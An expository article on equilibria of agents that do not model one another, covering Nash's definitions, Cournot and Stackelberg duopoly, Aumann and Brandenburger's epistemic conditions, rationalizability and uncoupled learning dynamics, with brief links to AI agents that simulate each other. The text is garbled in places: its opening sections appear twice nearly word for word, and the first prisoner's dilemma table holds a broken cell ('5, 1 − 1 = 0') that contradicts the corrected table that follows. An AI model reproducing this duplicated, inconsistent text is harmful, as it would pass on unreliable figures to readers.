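# Equilibria of agents that do not model one another, as a starting point for strategic reasoning about AI

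## Games, equilibrium and what it means to model another agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one player gets depends on what other players do. Players, also called agents, can be people, firms, states or computer programs. The central idea is equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player has a reason to change what they do if the others don't change. In many equilibrium models, each player responds to how the others behave, or to an average of their behaviour, without considering how they decide. A shopkeeper can set prices by looking at those in the shop across the road without any theory of how its owner thinks. Economists and AI researchers often start from equilibria of this kind because they are comparatively easy to compute, and then ask what changes when the players understand one another better. This question is practical for AI systems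 because one program can sometimes run a copy of another before dealing with it.

In the narrow sense that matters for these equilibria, modeling another agent means representing how it decides: its goals, its way of learning or its reasoning.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) gave the definitions that are still standard. A finite game has a set of players, a finite list of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each pure strategy. Nash assumed that each player acts independently, without coalitions or communication.

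The prisoner's dilemma is a very small game with an awkward result. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and the payoffs (own payoff first) are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 1 − 1 = 0 | 1, 1 |

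## Games, equilibrium and what it means to model another agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one player, or agent, gets depends on what others do. Players can be people, firms, states or computer programs. The central idea is equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player has a reason to change what it does if the others don't change. In many equilibrium models, each player responds to the others' behaviour, or to an average of it, without considering how they decide. A shopkeeper, for example, can set prices by looking at those in the shop across the road, without knowing how its owner thinks. Economists and AI researchers often start from equilibria of this kind because they are comparatively easy to compute, and then ask what changes when the players understand one another better. This question matters in practice for AI systems because one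 program can sometimes run a copy of another before dealing with it.

In the narrow sense that matters for these equilibria, modeling another agent means representing how it decides: its goals, its way of learning or its reasoning.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) gave the definitions that are still standard. A finite game has a set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of their pure strategies. Nash assumed that players act independently, without coalitions or communication.

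The prisoner's dilemma is a very small game with an awkward result. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In this game, defecting yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defecting is the best response to either move, so a player can work it out without any beliefs about the other player.

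A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. He constructed a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any pure strategy that would do better than the current mixture, then used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that the rule leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. In that combination, no player can gain by switching strategies, so it is an equilibrium.

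Nash's definition evaluates each player's strategy with the other players' strategies "held fixed". It does not specify how a player came to know those strategies, and what players must know is a separate question. It also assumes that a player's own choice carries no information about what others will choose, an assumption known as decoupled agency.

### A market with two sellers

The other running example goes back to 1838, when the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two proprietors selling identical water from two springs. Let the price be 120 minus the total quantity on sale, and let production cost nothing. If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, firm 1 earns *q*₁(120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). Treat *q*₂ as a constant, set the derivative to zero, and firm 1's best response is

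*q*₁ = (120 − *q*₂)/2.

Firm 2 has the same rule with the labels swapped. Both rules are satisfied only when each firm produces 40 units, where the price is 40 and each firm earns 1,600. This is the Cournot equilibrium and also the Nash equilibrium of the game in which both firms choose quantities at the same time.

Cournot reached this equilibrium by describing a process of adjustment. Suppose firm 1 starts at 60. Firm 2 responds with 30, firm 1 moves to 45, firm 2 to 37.5, firm 1 to 41.25, and so on, with each output half as far from 40 as the one before. Neither firm considers what the other wants. Each assumes its rival's current output is permanent and adjusts its own. That assumption is false until they reach equilibrium, because the rival keeps changing its output.

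The firms don't stop at 30 each because either could earn more by expanding its output. With both at 30, total output would be 60, the price would be 60, and each would earn 1,800, the most they can earn if they share profits equally. But the best response to 30 is 45, and a firm that switches to it earns 2,025 and leaves its rival with 1,350. If both firms can choose only between 30 and 40, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1,800 if both produce 30 and 1,600 if both produce 40. If only one produces 30, it earns 1,500 and the other earns 2,000.

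Cournot thought that the joint monopoly could last only through "a formal engagement" because people are shortsighted. A producer who breaks away gains for a while, then suffers when the other reacts. In this explanation, the firms end up at 40 partly because they fail to foresee each other's responses. Nash's definition doesn't require that failure, since 40 is the best response to 40 when both firms choose once and simultaneously. Because both explanations give the same number, it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

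### Degrees of modelling

Researchers use the word "model" more broadly than this. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as any function that takes in part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. By that definition, Cournot's firms have very crude models of each other. Modelling in the narrower sense starts with why other agents act as they do. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) distinguish players' reasons from their actions in a footnote to *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, noting that the actions are much easier to observe.

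The simplest case is an agent that does not represent other agents. An agent using Q-learning, a common method of learning by trial and error, keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward for each of its own actions in each situation. After every action, it shifts one estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus the value it expects from the next situation. Other agents affect those rewards, but the table has no entries for them, so the agent treats them as part of its environment.

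A slightly richer agent assumes that others choose each action with a fixed probability. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, a player estimates these probabilities from the frequencies of the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to them. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who cooperates a quarter of the time. With the payoffs above, defecting against this opponent earns 2 a round on average and cooperating earns 0.75, so the player correctly defects. Suppose the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Constant defection soon earns 1 a round, where steady cooperation would have earned 3. Further counting doesn't help, because the frequencies don't capture how the opponent's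 moves depend on the player's own.

The term "non-modelling" covers both an agent that has no model of other agents and one that treats them as a fixed pattern. Such an agent may still compute its best response perfectly, and in a stable environment it may need nothing more.

The next degree is to represent others as goal-seekers or learners. A firm does this when it derives its rival's rule, (120 − *q*)/2, from the assumption that the rival maximizes profit. A program does it when it anticipates how another program will learn, as in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA) by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017). In a setting with two learning agents, θ₁ and θ₂ are their adjustable parameters and *V*₁ is agent 1's long-run payoff. A naive learner treats the other agent as part of a fixed environment and changes θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise *V*₁(θ₁,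 θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can steer that step.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma 50 times. Naive pairs mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents, which model how the other learns, mostly ended in something close to tit-for-tat. This is decent evidence that modelling the other's learning can change the outcome of a repeated game. It doesn't apply to a single round, where defection is still the best response to whatever the other agent does. The LOLA agents also had exact derivatives of the other agent's payoff, which is more than most real rivals would reveal. A later variant instead inferred the opponent's policy from its behaviour, and still learned to cooperate in a simple grid world.

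An agent may go further and model others as reasoning about it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this category "theory of mind". The usual method starts with an assumed non-strategic player, computes the best response to it, then the best response to that, and so on. In the duopoly, firm 1 might suppose that firm 2 expects it to produce 60. Firm 2 would then choose 30, so firm 1 should choose 45. The same numbers appear in Cournot's story of adjustment over several periods of trading, but here firm 1 reaches them by reasoning before either firm has sold anything.

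The last case is direct access to another agent's decision procedure. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other, learn what it will do, and then play a best response. This access can be of little use to the simulator. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response whatever the simulation shows, so both players still defect. In the duopoly, access can even leave the simulator worse off. A firm that knows its rival will always simulate it can choose 60, confident that the rival will see this and cut back to 30. The simulated firm then earns 1,800 and the simulator earns 900.

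All of these degrees concern what the agents know, which is easy to confuse with what the analyst knows. An economist calculates the Cournot equilibrium by writing down both firms' profit functions and solving two equations together. Each firm in Cournot's story needs only its own profit function and the rival's current output. So an analyst may need to know everyone's payoffs to calculate an equilibrium even when the players don't need to know them.

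### Five outcomes for one market

Give the two firms different outlooks and the same market produces very different results.

*Cournot Duopoly* (Puu 1993) describes price-taking in a market of very many small firms, where each treats the market price as given however much it supplies. If production costs nothing, such a firm wants to sell more at any price above zero, so total output rises to 120, where the price is zero and no firm earns anything. Price-taking is implausible with two firms, since each would almost certainly notice that its own sales move the price, but it becomes more plausible as firms are added. Cournot's reasoning with *n* identical producers gives a price of 120/(*n* + 1), which is 40 for two firms, 10 for eleven and about 1.2 for a hundred.

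In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed the case in which one firm moves first and foresees the other's response. The leader knows that if it produces *q*, the follower will produce (120 − *q*)/2. The leader's profit is therefore *q*(120 − *q*)/2, which is greatest when *q* is 60. The follower then produces 30, the price is 30, and the leader earns 1,800 and the follower 900. The general formulas in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* by van Damme and Hurkens (1996) give the same figures when both firms have zero costs.

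The leader's extra 200 over Cournot depends on commitment as well as on understanding its rival. Once the follower has settled on 30, the leader would prefer to cut back to 45, so the result requires that the leader be unable to change its output and that the follower see this. If the leader loses the first move and its rival produces 40, it still does best by producing 40, even with perfect insight into the rival. Insight raises profit when the firm can also commit to an output. It can also raise profit against a rival that adjusts in Cournot's way, because such a rival will come down to 30 if the firm simply holds at 60.

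If both firms try to lead, each produces 60, expecting the other to follow, and the price falls to zero, so neither earns anything. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn 900 by cutting its output to 30. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, trace the failure to each firm's false assumption about the other, though they also show that such a contest can persist among retailers if their supplier compensates them. Van Damme and Hurkens call the contest "Stackelberg warfare". They credit the economist Thomas Schelling with seeing the trade-off behind it, which is that commitment is valuable to a player if only that player commits, but may be ruinous if both do.

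| Outlook of the firms | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the price as given | 120 in total | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Each takes the other's output as given (Cournot) | 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| One leads, the other follows | 60 and 30 | 30 | 1,800 and 900 |
| Both try to lead | 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Joint monopoly by agreement | 30 and 30 | 60 | 1,800 and 1,800 |

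Firms do not model one another in either price-taking or Cournot play, and both are reasonable baselines, meaning simple equilibria that a richer model is built from or compared against. When one firm becomes a foresighted leader, the choice of baseline determines whether the follower's profit and the firms' combined profit appear to rise or fall. Compared with Cournot, the leader gains 200 and the follower loses 700, so their combined profit falls by 500. Compared with price-taking, the leader gains 1,800 and the follower gains 900. Any claim about how much modelling raises profits therefore needs to name its baseline.

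The table also shows that it is not always possible to infer from results whether agents model one another. If two price-takers split the market evenly, they produce 60 each at a price of zero. Two would-be leaders do the same, although each has an elaborate but mistaken model of its rival and the price-takers have none.

### Four uses of a baseline

People put non-modelling equilibria to four different uses, and a baseline that serves well for one may be useless for another.

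One use is to approximate a harder equilibrium with a simpler one. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, wanted to study industries in which every firm tracks the state of every competitor. Even with 20 firms and 40 possible states each, storing one firm's decision rule would take more than 20 million gigabytes, so they let each firm consult only its own state and the long-run average state of the industry. This use requires evidence that the error is small. Having many firms does not guarantee a small error, because a strategy that ignores a dominant firm will do badly however many small firms there are. In their companion work, the approximation was accurate in one example where four firms had nearly the whole market, but in another it failed until there were over a thousand firms.

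A baseline can also be the bottom step in reasoning about reasoning. It must then give a believable account of what an unsophisticated player does, because the higher steps build on it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues list the need to specify the basic strategies in advance as a limitation of the method. The choice of bottom strategy can greatly affect the result. In the duopoly, two rounds of best responses lead to 45 if the bottom player produces 60, but to 30 if the bottom player produces nothing.

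A baseline used for comparison should differ from the richer model only in the thing under study. A game from Kovařík and colleagues nearly meets this standard. In it, Alice must decide whether to entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system. Without simulation, she expects betrayal and walks away. If she can simulate the system for $7,000 and nothing else changes, there is an equilibrium in which Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. The equilibrium in which she walks away still exists, so the measured benefit assumes that the players find the better of the two. The comparison between Cournot and the leader is less controlled, since it changes both the order of moves and the leader's foresight.

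Finally, a baseline can serve as the default outcome, which is what the parties expect if they fail to agree. It then has to be a credible forecast of what they would do if talks broke down, not just a simple or familiar model. If the two firms would fall back on Cournot play, an agreement to produce 30 each is worth 200 to each firm. If they would fight for leadership instead, the same agreement is worth 1,800 to each.

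## What players must know about one another in a Nash equilibrium

Nash's definition doesn't specify how players came to play their strategies, so knowing that they are in equilibrium isn't enough to tell whether they model one another. They can reach the same equilibrium by working through each other's reasoning or without any idea of each other's goals.

### Two readings in Nash's thesis

Nash described both routes in the last pages of his 1950 doctoral thesis. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), neither description appears in his other publications. Economists adopted the route through reasoning as the standard interpretation. The route through experience, which Nash called "mass action", was still little known in the early 1990s.

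In the reasoning version, rational players who know the full structure of the game play it once. According to Nash, a rational prediction of their play should be unique, the players should be able to deduce it, and knowing it should not give any of them a reason to depart from it. Suppose a theory predicts that the two firms in the duopoly will produce 45 and 37.5. Firm 2 has no reason to depart, since 37.5 is the best response to 45. But firm 1's best response to 37.5 is 41.25, so if it believed the prediction it would not produce 45. Only 40 and 40 gives neither firm a reason to depart. To work this out, each firm needs to know both profit functions and has to assume that the other reasons as it does. This is modelling in the full sense, and Nash called the interpretation "quite strongly" rationalistic and idealizing. His argument shows that a unique rational prediction must be an equilibrium,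 but not that every game has a unique rational prediction.

The mass-action version requires much less of the players. Each position in the game has a large population, and chance draws one member of each to play. Participants need not know the structure of the game or have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They only gather evidence about how well their own strategies do. Nash assumed that the share of each population using each strategy has become stable. Because chance does the matching and nobody colludes, facing these populations is like facing opponents who randomise independently, with probabilities equal to those shares. Participants learn the average payoff of each of their strategies and use only the best ones. Every strategy in use is then a best response to the other populations, so the shares form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium can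 be mixed even if no individual randomises, since half of a population can always play heads while the other half always plays tails.

Nash equilibrium can describe agents that do not model one another if the share of participants using each strategy becomes stable (whether learning achieves this is a separate problem) and participants find out what their unused strategies would earn. The economist Jörgen Weibull, in a contribution to Kuhn and colleagues, shows that a population can stay unchanged outside equilibrium if its members only copy strategies already in use. In a prisoner's dilemma where everyone cooperates, people who only copy would never discover that defecting against a cooperator earns 5.

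The two versions also help answer an old objection to Cournot. Critics asked why firms that understood their market would keep treating a rival's output as permanent when it kept changing. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, replies that the critics assumed knowledge that Cournot never gave the firms. Firms that know the market can go straight to 40, while those that don't have to proceed by trial and error, as Cournot's monopolist does in an earlier chapter when finding the best price without seeing the demand curve. Streb adds that Nash thought mass action could work even with few participants, as long as they were unaware of their interdependence, which is a demanding assumption for two firms selling the same water.

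### How little the players need to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the weakest assumptions about knowledge that guarantee an equilibrium. They call a player rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and they define knowing something as assigning it probability 1.

Aumann and Brandenburger's "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" begins with a preliminary observation. If each player is rational, knows its own payoff function, and knows the strategies the others have chosen, then the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows because each player's choice is optimal given its beliefs and those beliefs are correct, so each choice is a best response to the others. No player needs to know another's payoffs, or even that another player is rational.

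Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a coordination game between two players, Rowena and Colin. Each gets 2 if Rowena plays C and Colin plays c, 1 if they play D and d, and nothing otherwise. In their example, Rowena plays D, Colin plays d, and each is certain of the other's move, so they are in equilibrium, though both would get more from C and c. Yet Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is playing d by mistake. She thinks he may consider C and D equally likely, in which case c would give him an expected payoff of 1 and d only ½. Her doubt about his reasoning doesn't affect her choice, because she is sure of what he will do.

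Players often don't know each other's moves and have only a conjecture, meaning a probability for each move the other might make. Aumann and Brandenburger treat mixed strategies as conjectures, so "half heads, half tails" describes Colin's uncertainty about Rowena, who need not randomise. They prove that in a two-player game, if both players know both payoff functions, know that both are rational, and know both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

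Colin knows what Rowena wants, what she expects him to do, and that she is rational, so he can give positive probability only to moves that are best responses to her conjecture. The same holds for her beliefs about him, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best responses to the other.

The equilibrium here is in the players' beliefs, and their actual moves may not be best replies to each other. In matching pennies, Rowena and Colin each put down a coin. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins if they differ. If each considers the other equally likely to show heads or tails, their beliefs are in equilibrium. They may still both show heads, and Colin will then wish he had shown tails.

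Many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written that equilibrium analysis depends on common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The two-player theorem requires only mutual knowledge, in which everyone knows something but need not know that the others know it. The theorem still requires more knowledge of the other player's mind than the preliminary observation does, because each player must know the other's payoffs and know that the other is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger report that neither requirement can be dropped.

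A person might know another's conjecture, though this may seem odd. In their example, a car buyer knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. They offer this as a possibility and say they don't want to make too much of it.

With three or more players the conditions are stronger:

- The players have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information.
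- They all know the payoff functions, and they all know that everyone is rational.
- Their conjectures are common knowledge.

It then follows that everyone else holds the same conjecture about any given player, and that these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. (Formally, the common prior must give some positive probability to the last two conditions holding together.)

The extra conditions do more than stop two players disagreeing about a third, as a further example shows. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between two bets. One pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't, and the other always pays 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the risky bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the safe 2. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case in which Matt thinks the coins will match with probability ¾, which makes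 the risky bet worth 2.25, so he takes it. He agrees with the others that each coin, taken separately, is equally likely to show either side, but his information leads him to expect that the two will tend to match. The players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and they all know one another's conjectures. They are still not in equilibrium, because the conjectures are not common knowledge. In another version, the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior, and the players are again not in equilibrium.

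These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can "blunder" into an equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger put it, without knowing much about anything.

### Knowing what others do and knowing why

A player who is certain of the others' actions doesn't need to know their reasons to choose its best response. Suppose a firm knows that its rival will produce 40 units. The firm's best response is also to produce 40, whether the rival is maximising profit, holds a licence for exactly 40 units, or has never thought about changing its output.

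The reasons for a rival's output start to matter when circumstances change. Suppose a new tax adds 30 to the rival's cost per unit but doesn't affect the firm's own costs. A profit-maximising rival now follows the rule (90 − *q*)/2, where *q* is the firm's output, and in the new equilibrium the firm produces 50 and the rival 20. If both firms understand this, they can switch to those outputs on the day the tax begins. A firm that knows only its rival's past output has no reason to change its own output from 40 until the rival's falls. If the rival's licence holds it to its past output, that output won't fall, and a firm that assumed profit maximisation will predict it wrongly. Past behaviour is therefore a good substitute for understanding a rival's reasons only while the conditions that produced it last.

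Knowing what others do can also keep players in an equilibrium without leading them to one. Hart and Mas-Colell study adjustment rules that cannot guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium. They point out that players use the same information in these rules as the preliminary observation assumes they have, namely the others' strategies and their own payoffs.

### Reasoning that stops short of equilibrium

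Bernheim (1984) and Pearce (1984) independently worked out what players could conclude if they had no record to go on and knew only the game and one another's rationality. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim argued that a player may have many reasons to choose a Nash strategy, but that rationality alone does not require it. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce likewise found that rationalizable combinations of strategies are not always Nash equilibria.

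To find the rationalizable strategies, start with every strategy and keep those that are a best response to something the other player might do. Then keep only those that are a best response to something still on the other player's list, and repeat until nothing more drops out. (The general definition also allows for uncertain beliefs about what the other will do.)

In the duopoly, this procedure leads to equilibrium. A rational firm never produces more than 60, the best response to a rival that produces nothing. If each firm knows this about the other, neither will produce less than 30, the best response to 60. If each knows that too, neither will produce more than 45, and after one more such step neither will produce less than 37.5. The range keeps narrowing until only 40 is left. The firms need no history of play to reach it, but they have to represent each other's reasoning to an unlimited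 depth.

With a third firm that also has zero costs, the procedure rules out outputs above 60 and then nothing more. The Nash equilibrium is now 30 each. A rational firm still produces between 0 and 60, so a firm's two rivals together may produce anything from 0 to 120. The best responses to those totals run from 60 down to 0, which is the range the firm started with, so further reasoning doesn't narrow it. *On the Dominance Solvability of Cournot Games* (1995) credits Bernheim with the general result that, in linear markets with enough firms, every output from zero to the monopoly quantity survives. Nash equilibrium therefore gives a definite price that falls as firms enter, while rationality alone gives almost no forecast.

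Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, dispute that rationalizability is the better account of rational players. On their account, Nash's theory requires a player's action to be best against all of its predictions about the other player, while rationalizability requires it to be best against only some prediction. They object that a player who follows the weaker requirement is picking a prediction arbitrarily and assuming that the other player does the same. This is a fair criticism of rationalizability as advice, but it gives less support to Nash equilibrium as a forecast, because players with no good grounds for a prediction may well predict wrongly. Hu and Kaneko also accept that when a game has several competing equilibria, players may need something beyond payoffs and logic, such as a social norm.

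### Two conventions

Rowena and Colin's payoffs also fit two firms that must each choose a file format. Each firm gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose the payoffs and both firms' rationality are common knowledge.

Both formats are rationalizable, since A is the best response to A and B is the best response to B. Reasoning alone does not rule out a mismatch. Firm 1 can choose A because it expects firm 2 to choose A, while firm 2 chooses B because it expects firm 1 to choose B. Each firm can justify its expectation with a consistent account of the other's thinking, yet both earn nothing. Two programs that meet once with no shared history could be in this position, which is one reason to doubt that AI bargainers would reach an equilibrium.

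Requiring a Nash equilibrium rules out the mismatches but allows both conventions, as well as a mixed equilibrium in which each firm chooses A with probability ⅓ and earns only ⅔ on average.

Both firms prefer A, and perhaps most rational firms would choose it. But a firm that expects its partner to choose B loses by choosing A, even if it knows that both would rather be using A. "Choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone" is an additional principle, and the firms have to expect each other to follow it. Hu and Kaneko allow for such a principle, and also for one based on experience, where past play makes one equilibrium stand out. They compare the one based on experience to Thomas Schelling's focal points, solutions that people converge on because each expects the others to notice them too.

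Players can also settle on an equilibrium through experience, with much less reasoning. Suppose a large population of firms meet in random pairs, and 90 per cent of them use B. Choosing A then earns 0.2 on average and choosing B earns 0.9. A newcomer who knows only these two averages will choose B, without knowing what the other firms want. If more than a third of firms use A, then A earns more on average, and firms that follow the averages will move towards it. If fewer do, they will move towards B. The population's history thus determines which convention it adopts, which common knowledge of rationality could not do, though the result may be the worse convention. Once everyone uses B, a firm that switches to A alone earns nothing, even though all of them would earn twice as much if they switched together.

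## Whether agents that ignore each other's goals reach equilibrium

Two firms that adjust in Cournot's way reach equilibrium at 40 units each without knowing anything about each other's profits. But no adjustment rule in a very broad class leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, because the agents don't know each other's payoffs. If one did, Nash equilibrium would be a safe long-run forecast for agents that watch what others do without considering why.

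### Why some direction is unstable

Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule of adjustment uncoupled if a player's changes depend only on its own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing. If *x* lists all the players' current mixed strategies and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff function, an uncoupled rule has the form

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*x*; *u*ᵢ),

with no other player's payoffs in it. Fictitious play fits this form once time is continuous, and so does Cournot's adjustment if the firms move gradually. The players need not be sensible, since a rule that sent them towards their worst options would count too.

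No uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof assumes that the rule is smooth and deterministic, and that players return to the equilibrium after any small push away from it. Without the restriction to uncoupled rules, the problem would be trivial, because the players could compute the equilibrium and move straight to it. That computation requires everyone's payoffs, and a player following an uncoupled rule can't use the other players' payoffs.

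One of the two proofs uses a game from the economist James Jordan. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 point for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. A player who fails to differ gets 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability ½.

If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that succeeding with heads pays 1.083, player 3 is indifferent between heads and tails only if player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.52. In the new equilibrium, player 1 is therefore at 0.52 and the other two are still at 0.5. A rule that converges in this new game must keep player 1 at 0.52 when the others are at 0.5. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule it behaves the same way in both. It must therefore also stay at 0.52 in the original game when the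 others are at 0.5, even though its equilibrium probability there is 0.5. The same argument works for every value near 0.5, so player 1 never corrects its error directly, and neither do the others.

The Jacobian matrix records how each player's rate of change responds to a small change in each player's probability. Its diagonal entries, which are the players' responses to their own probabilities, are all zero. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they add up to zero. Their real parts are the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink, and a stable equilibrium needs all of them to be negative, which is impossible if they sum to zero. The proof's assumptions rule out the case where every real part is zero, so at least one is positive, and displacements in that direction grow.

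Suppose each player simply moves away from whichever side its target favours:

rate of *x*₁ = −(*x*₂ − ½), rate of *x*₂ = −(*x*₃ − ½), rate of *x*₃ = −(*x*₁ − ½).

The eigenvalues are −1 and ½ ± 0.87*i*. If all three players start at 0.6, they return to ½ together. From almost any other starting point, they spiral away from the equilibrium.

Economists had known since the 1960s that various payoff-improving rules fail to converge in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell trace the failure to missing information, since their result doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs. The result doesn't require three players either, because their other proof uses two players who each choose a point on a disk.

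Aumann and Brandenburger's players needed no more information than this to be in equilibrium, but Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that reaching an equilibrium requires more than being in one. In Jordan's game, no player has a reason to change strategy when all three choose each action with probability ½, but the players' information isn't enough to lead them there.

### Memory, chance and their costs

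The theorem covers players who react only to the current state of play. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) give each player extra internal variables, such as a forecast or a summary of past payoffs. Earlier work had shown that players who respond to where payoffs are heading can learn the mixed equilibrium of Jordan's game while remaining uncoupled. Toonsi and Shamma show that uncoupled players with extra variables can do the same in any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player plays every action with positive probability, provided the equilibrium meets a mild technical condition and play starts close enough to it.

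None of these learning rules reaches equilibrium in every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) constructs pairs of games in which any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one must fail on the other. A designer therefore has to fit the rule to the game, and may do so using knowledge of everyone's payoffs that the agents themselves lack. Some of the rules would also be strange to build. According to the same paper, rules that reach the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, such as the choice of a file format, must be internally unstable.

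*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) found that players who experiment at random and recall only the last two periods can also reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1, if the game has one. Under one such rule, a player repeats its action if no one changed actions between the last two periods and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. Once the players have played an equilibrium twice in a row, they all stay there. They eventually leave any other combination of actions, because at least one player isn't best responding and will try something else.

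This is closer to exhaustive search than to learning. If ten players have two actions each and the game has a single pure equilibrium, a round of random play has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting it, and the chance of hitting it twice in a row is about one in a million. Better procedures can't remove the problem in general. Hart and Yishay Mansour show in a chapter of *Simple Adaptive Strategies* (2013) that, to reach a Nash equilibrium through an uncoupled procedure, players must in the worst case communicate a number of bits, through their moves or otherwise, that grows exponentially with the number of players.

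Agents may reach equilibrium more easily in typical games than in the worst cases. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, when the number of players is large relative to the number of actions each has, one simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one (leaving aside games with ties in payoffs). This result is encouraging if payoffs resemble random draws, but only modestly reassuring for markets and conflicts, where payoffs have a structure that random draws lack.

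Even agents that know each other's goals may not reach equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) exhibits games in which no dynamics, coupled or uncoupled, converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this proof relies on a game with special numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, the players can pick one equilibrium and move directly toward it, but computing even one step of that path is as hard as computing the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule whose steps are easy to compute converges in every game unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute, which complexity theorists generally doubt. The difficulty of computing equilibria is therefore probably an obstacle, in addition to ignorance of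 others' payoffs.

### What regret can achieve

Uncoupled players can reliably reach a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. The definition uses an imaginary referee who draws a combination of moves at random, with odds the players know, and privately tells each player its own move. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if obeying is always a best response when the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves are drawn independently.

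In Jordan's game, suppose the referee is equally likely to pick any of the six combinations that are neither all heads nor all tails. A player told to choose heads can work out that its target has been told tails in two cases out of three, so it obeys. Each player then succeeds two thirds of the time, compared with half the time in the Nash equilibrium.

Players can approach the set of correlated equilibria without any referee by a method called regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published in 2000. Suppose that a player chose *j* in the latest of *t* rounds. For every alternative *k* it computes

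*D*(*j*, *k*) = (1/*t*) × the sum of [payoff from *k* − payoff from *j*],

where the sum runs over the past rounds in which it chose *j* and uses the others' actual moves. The regret is *D* if *D* is positive and zero otherwise. The player switches to *k* with probability regret/*μ* and otherwise repeats *j*. The constant *μ* is large enough that some chance of repeating always remains.

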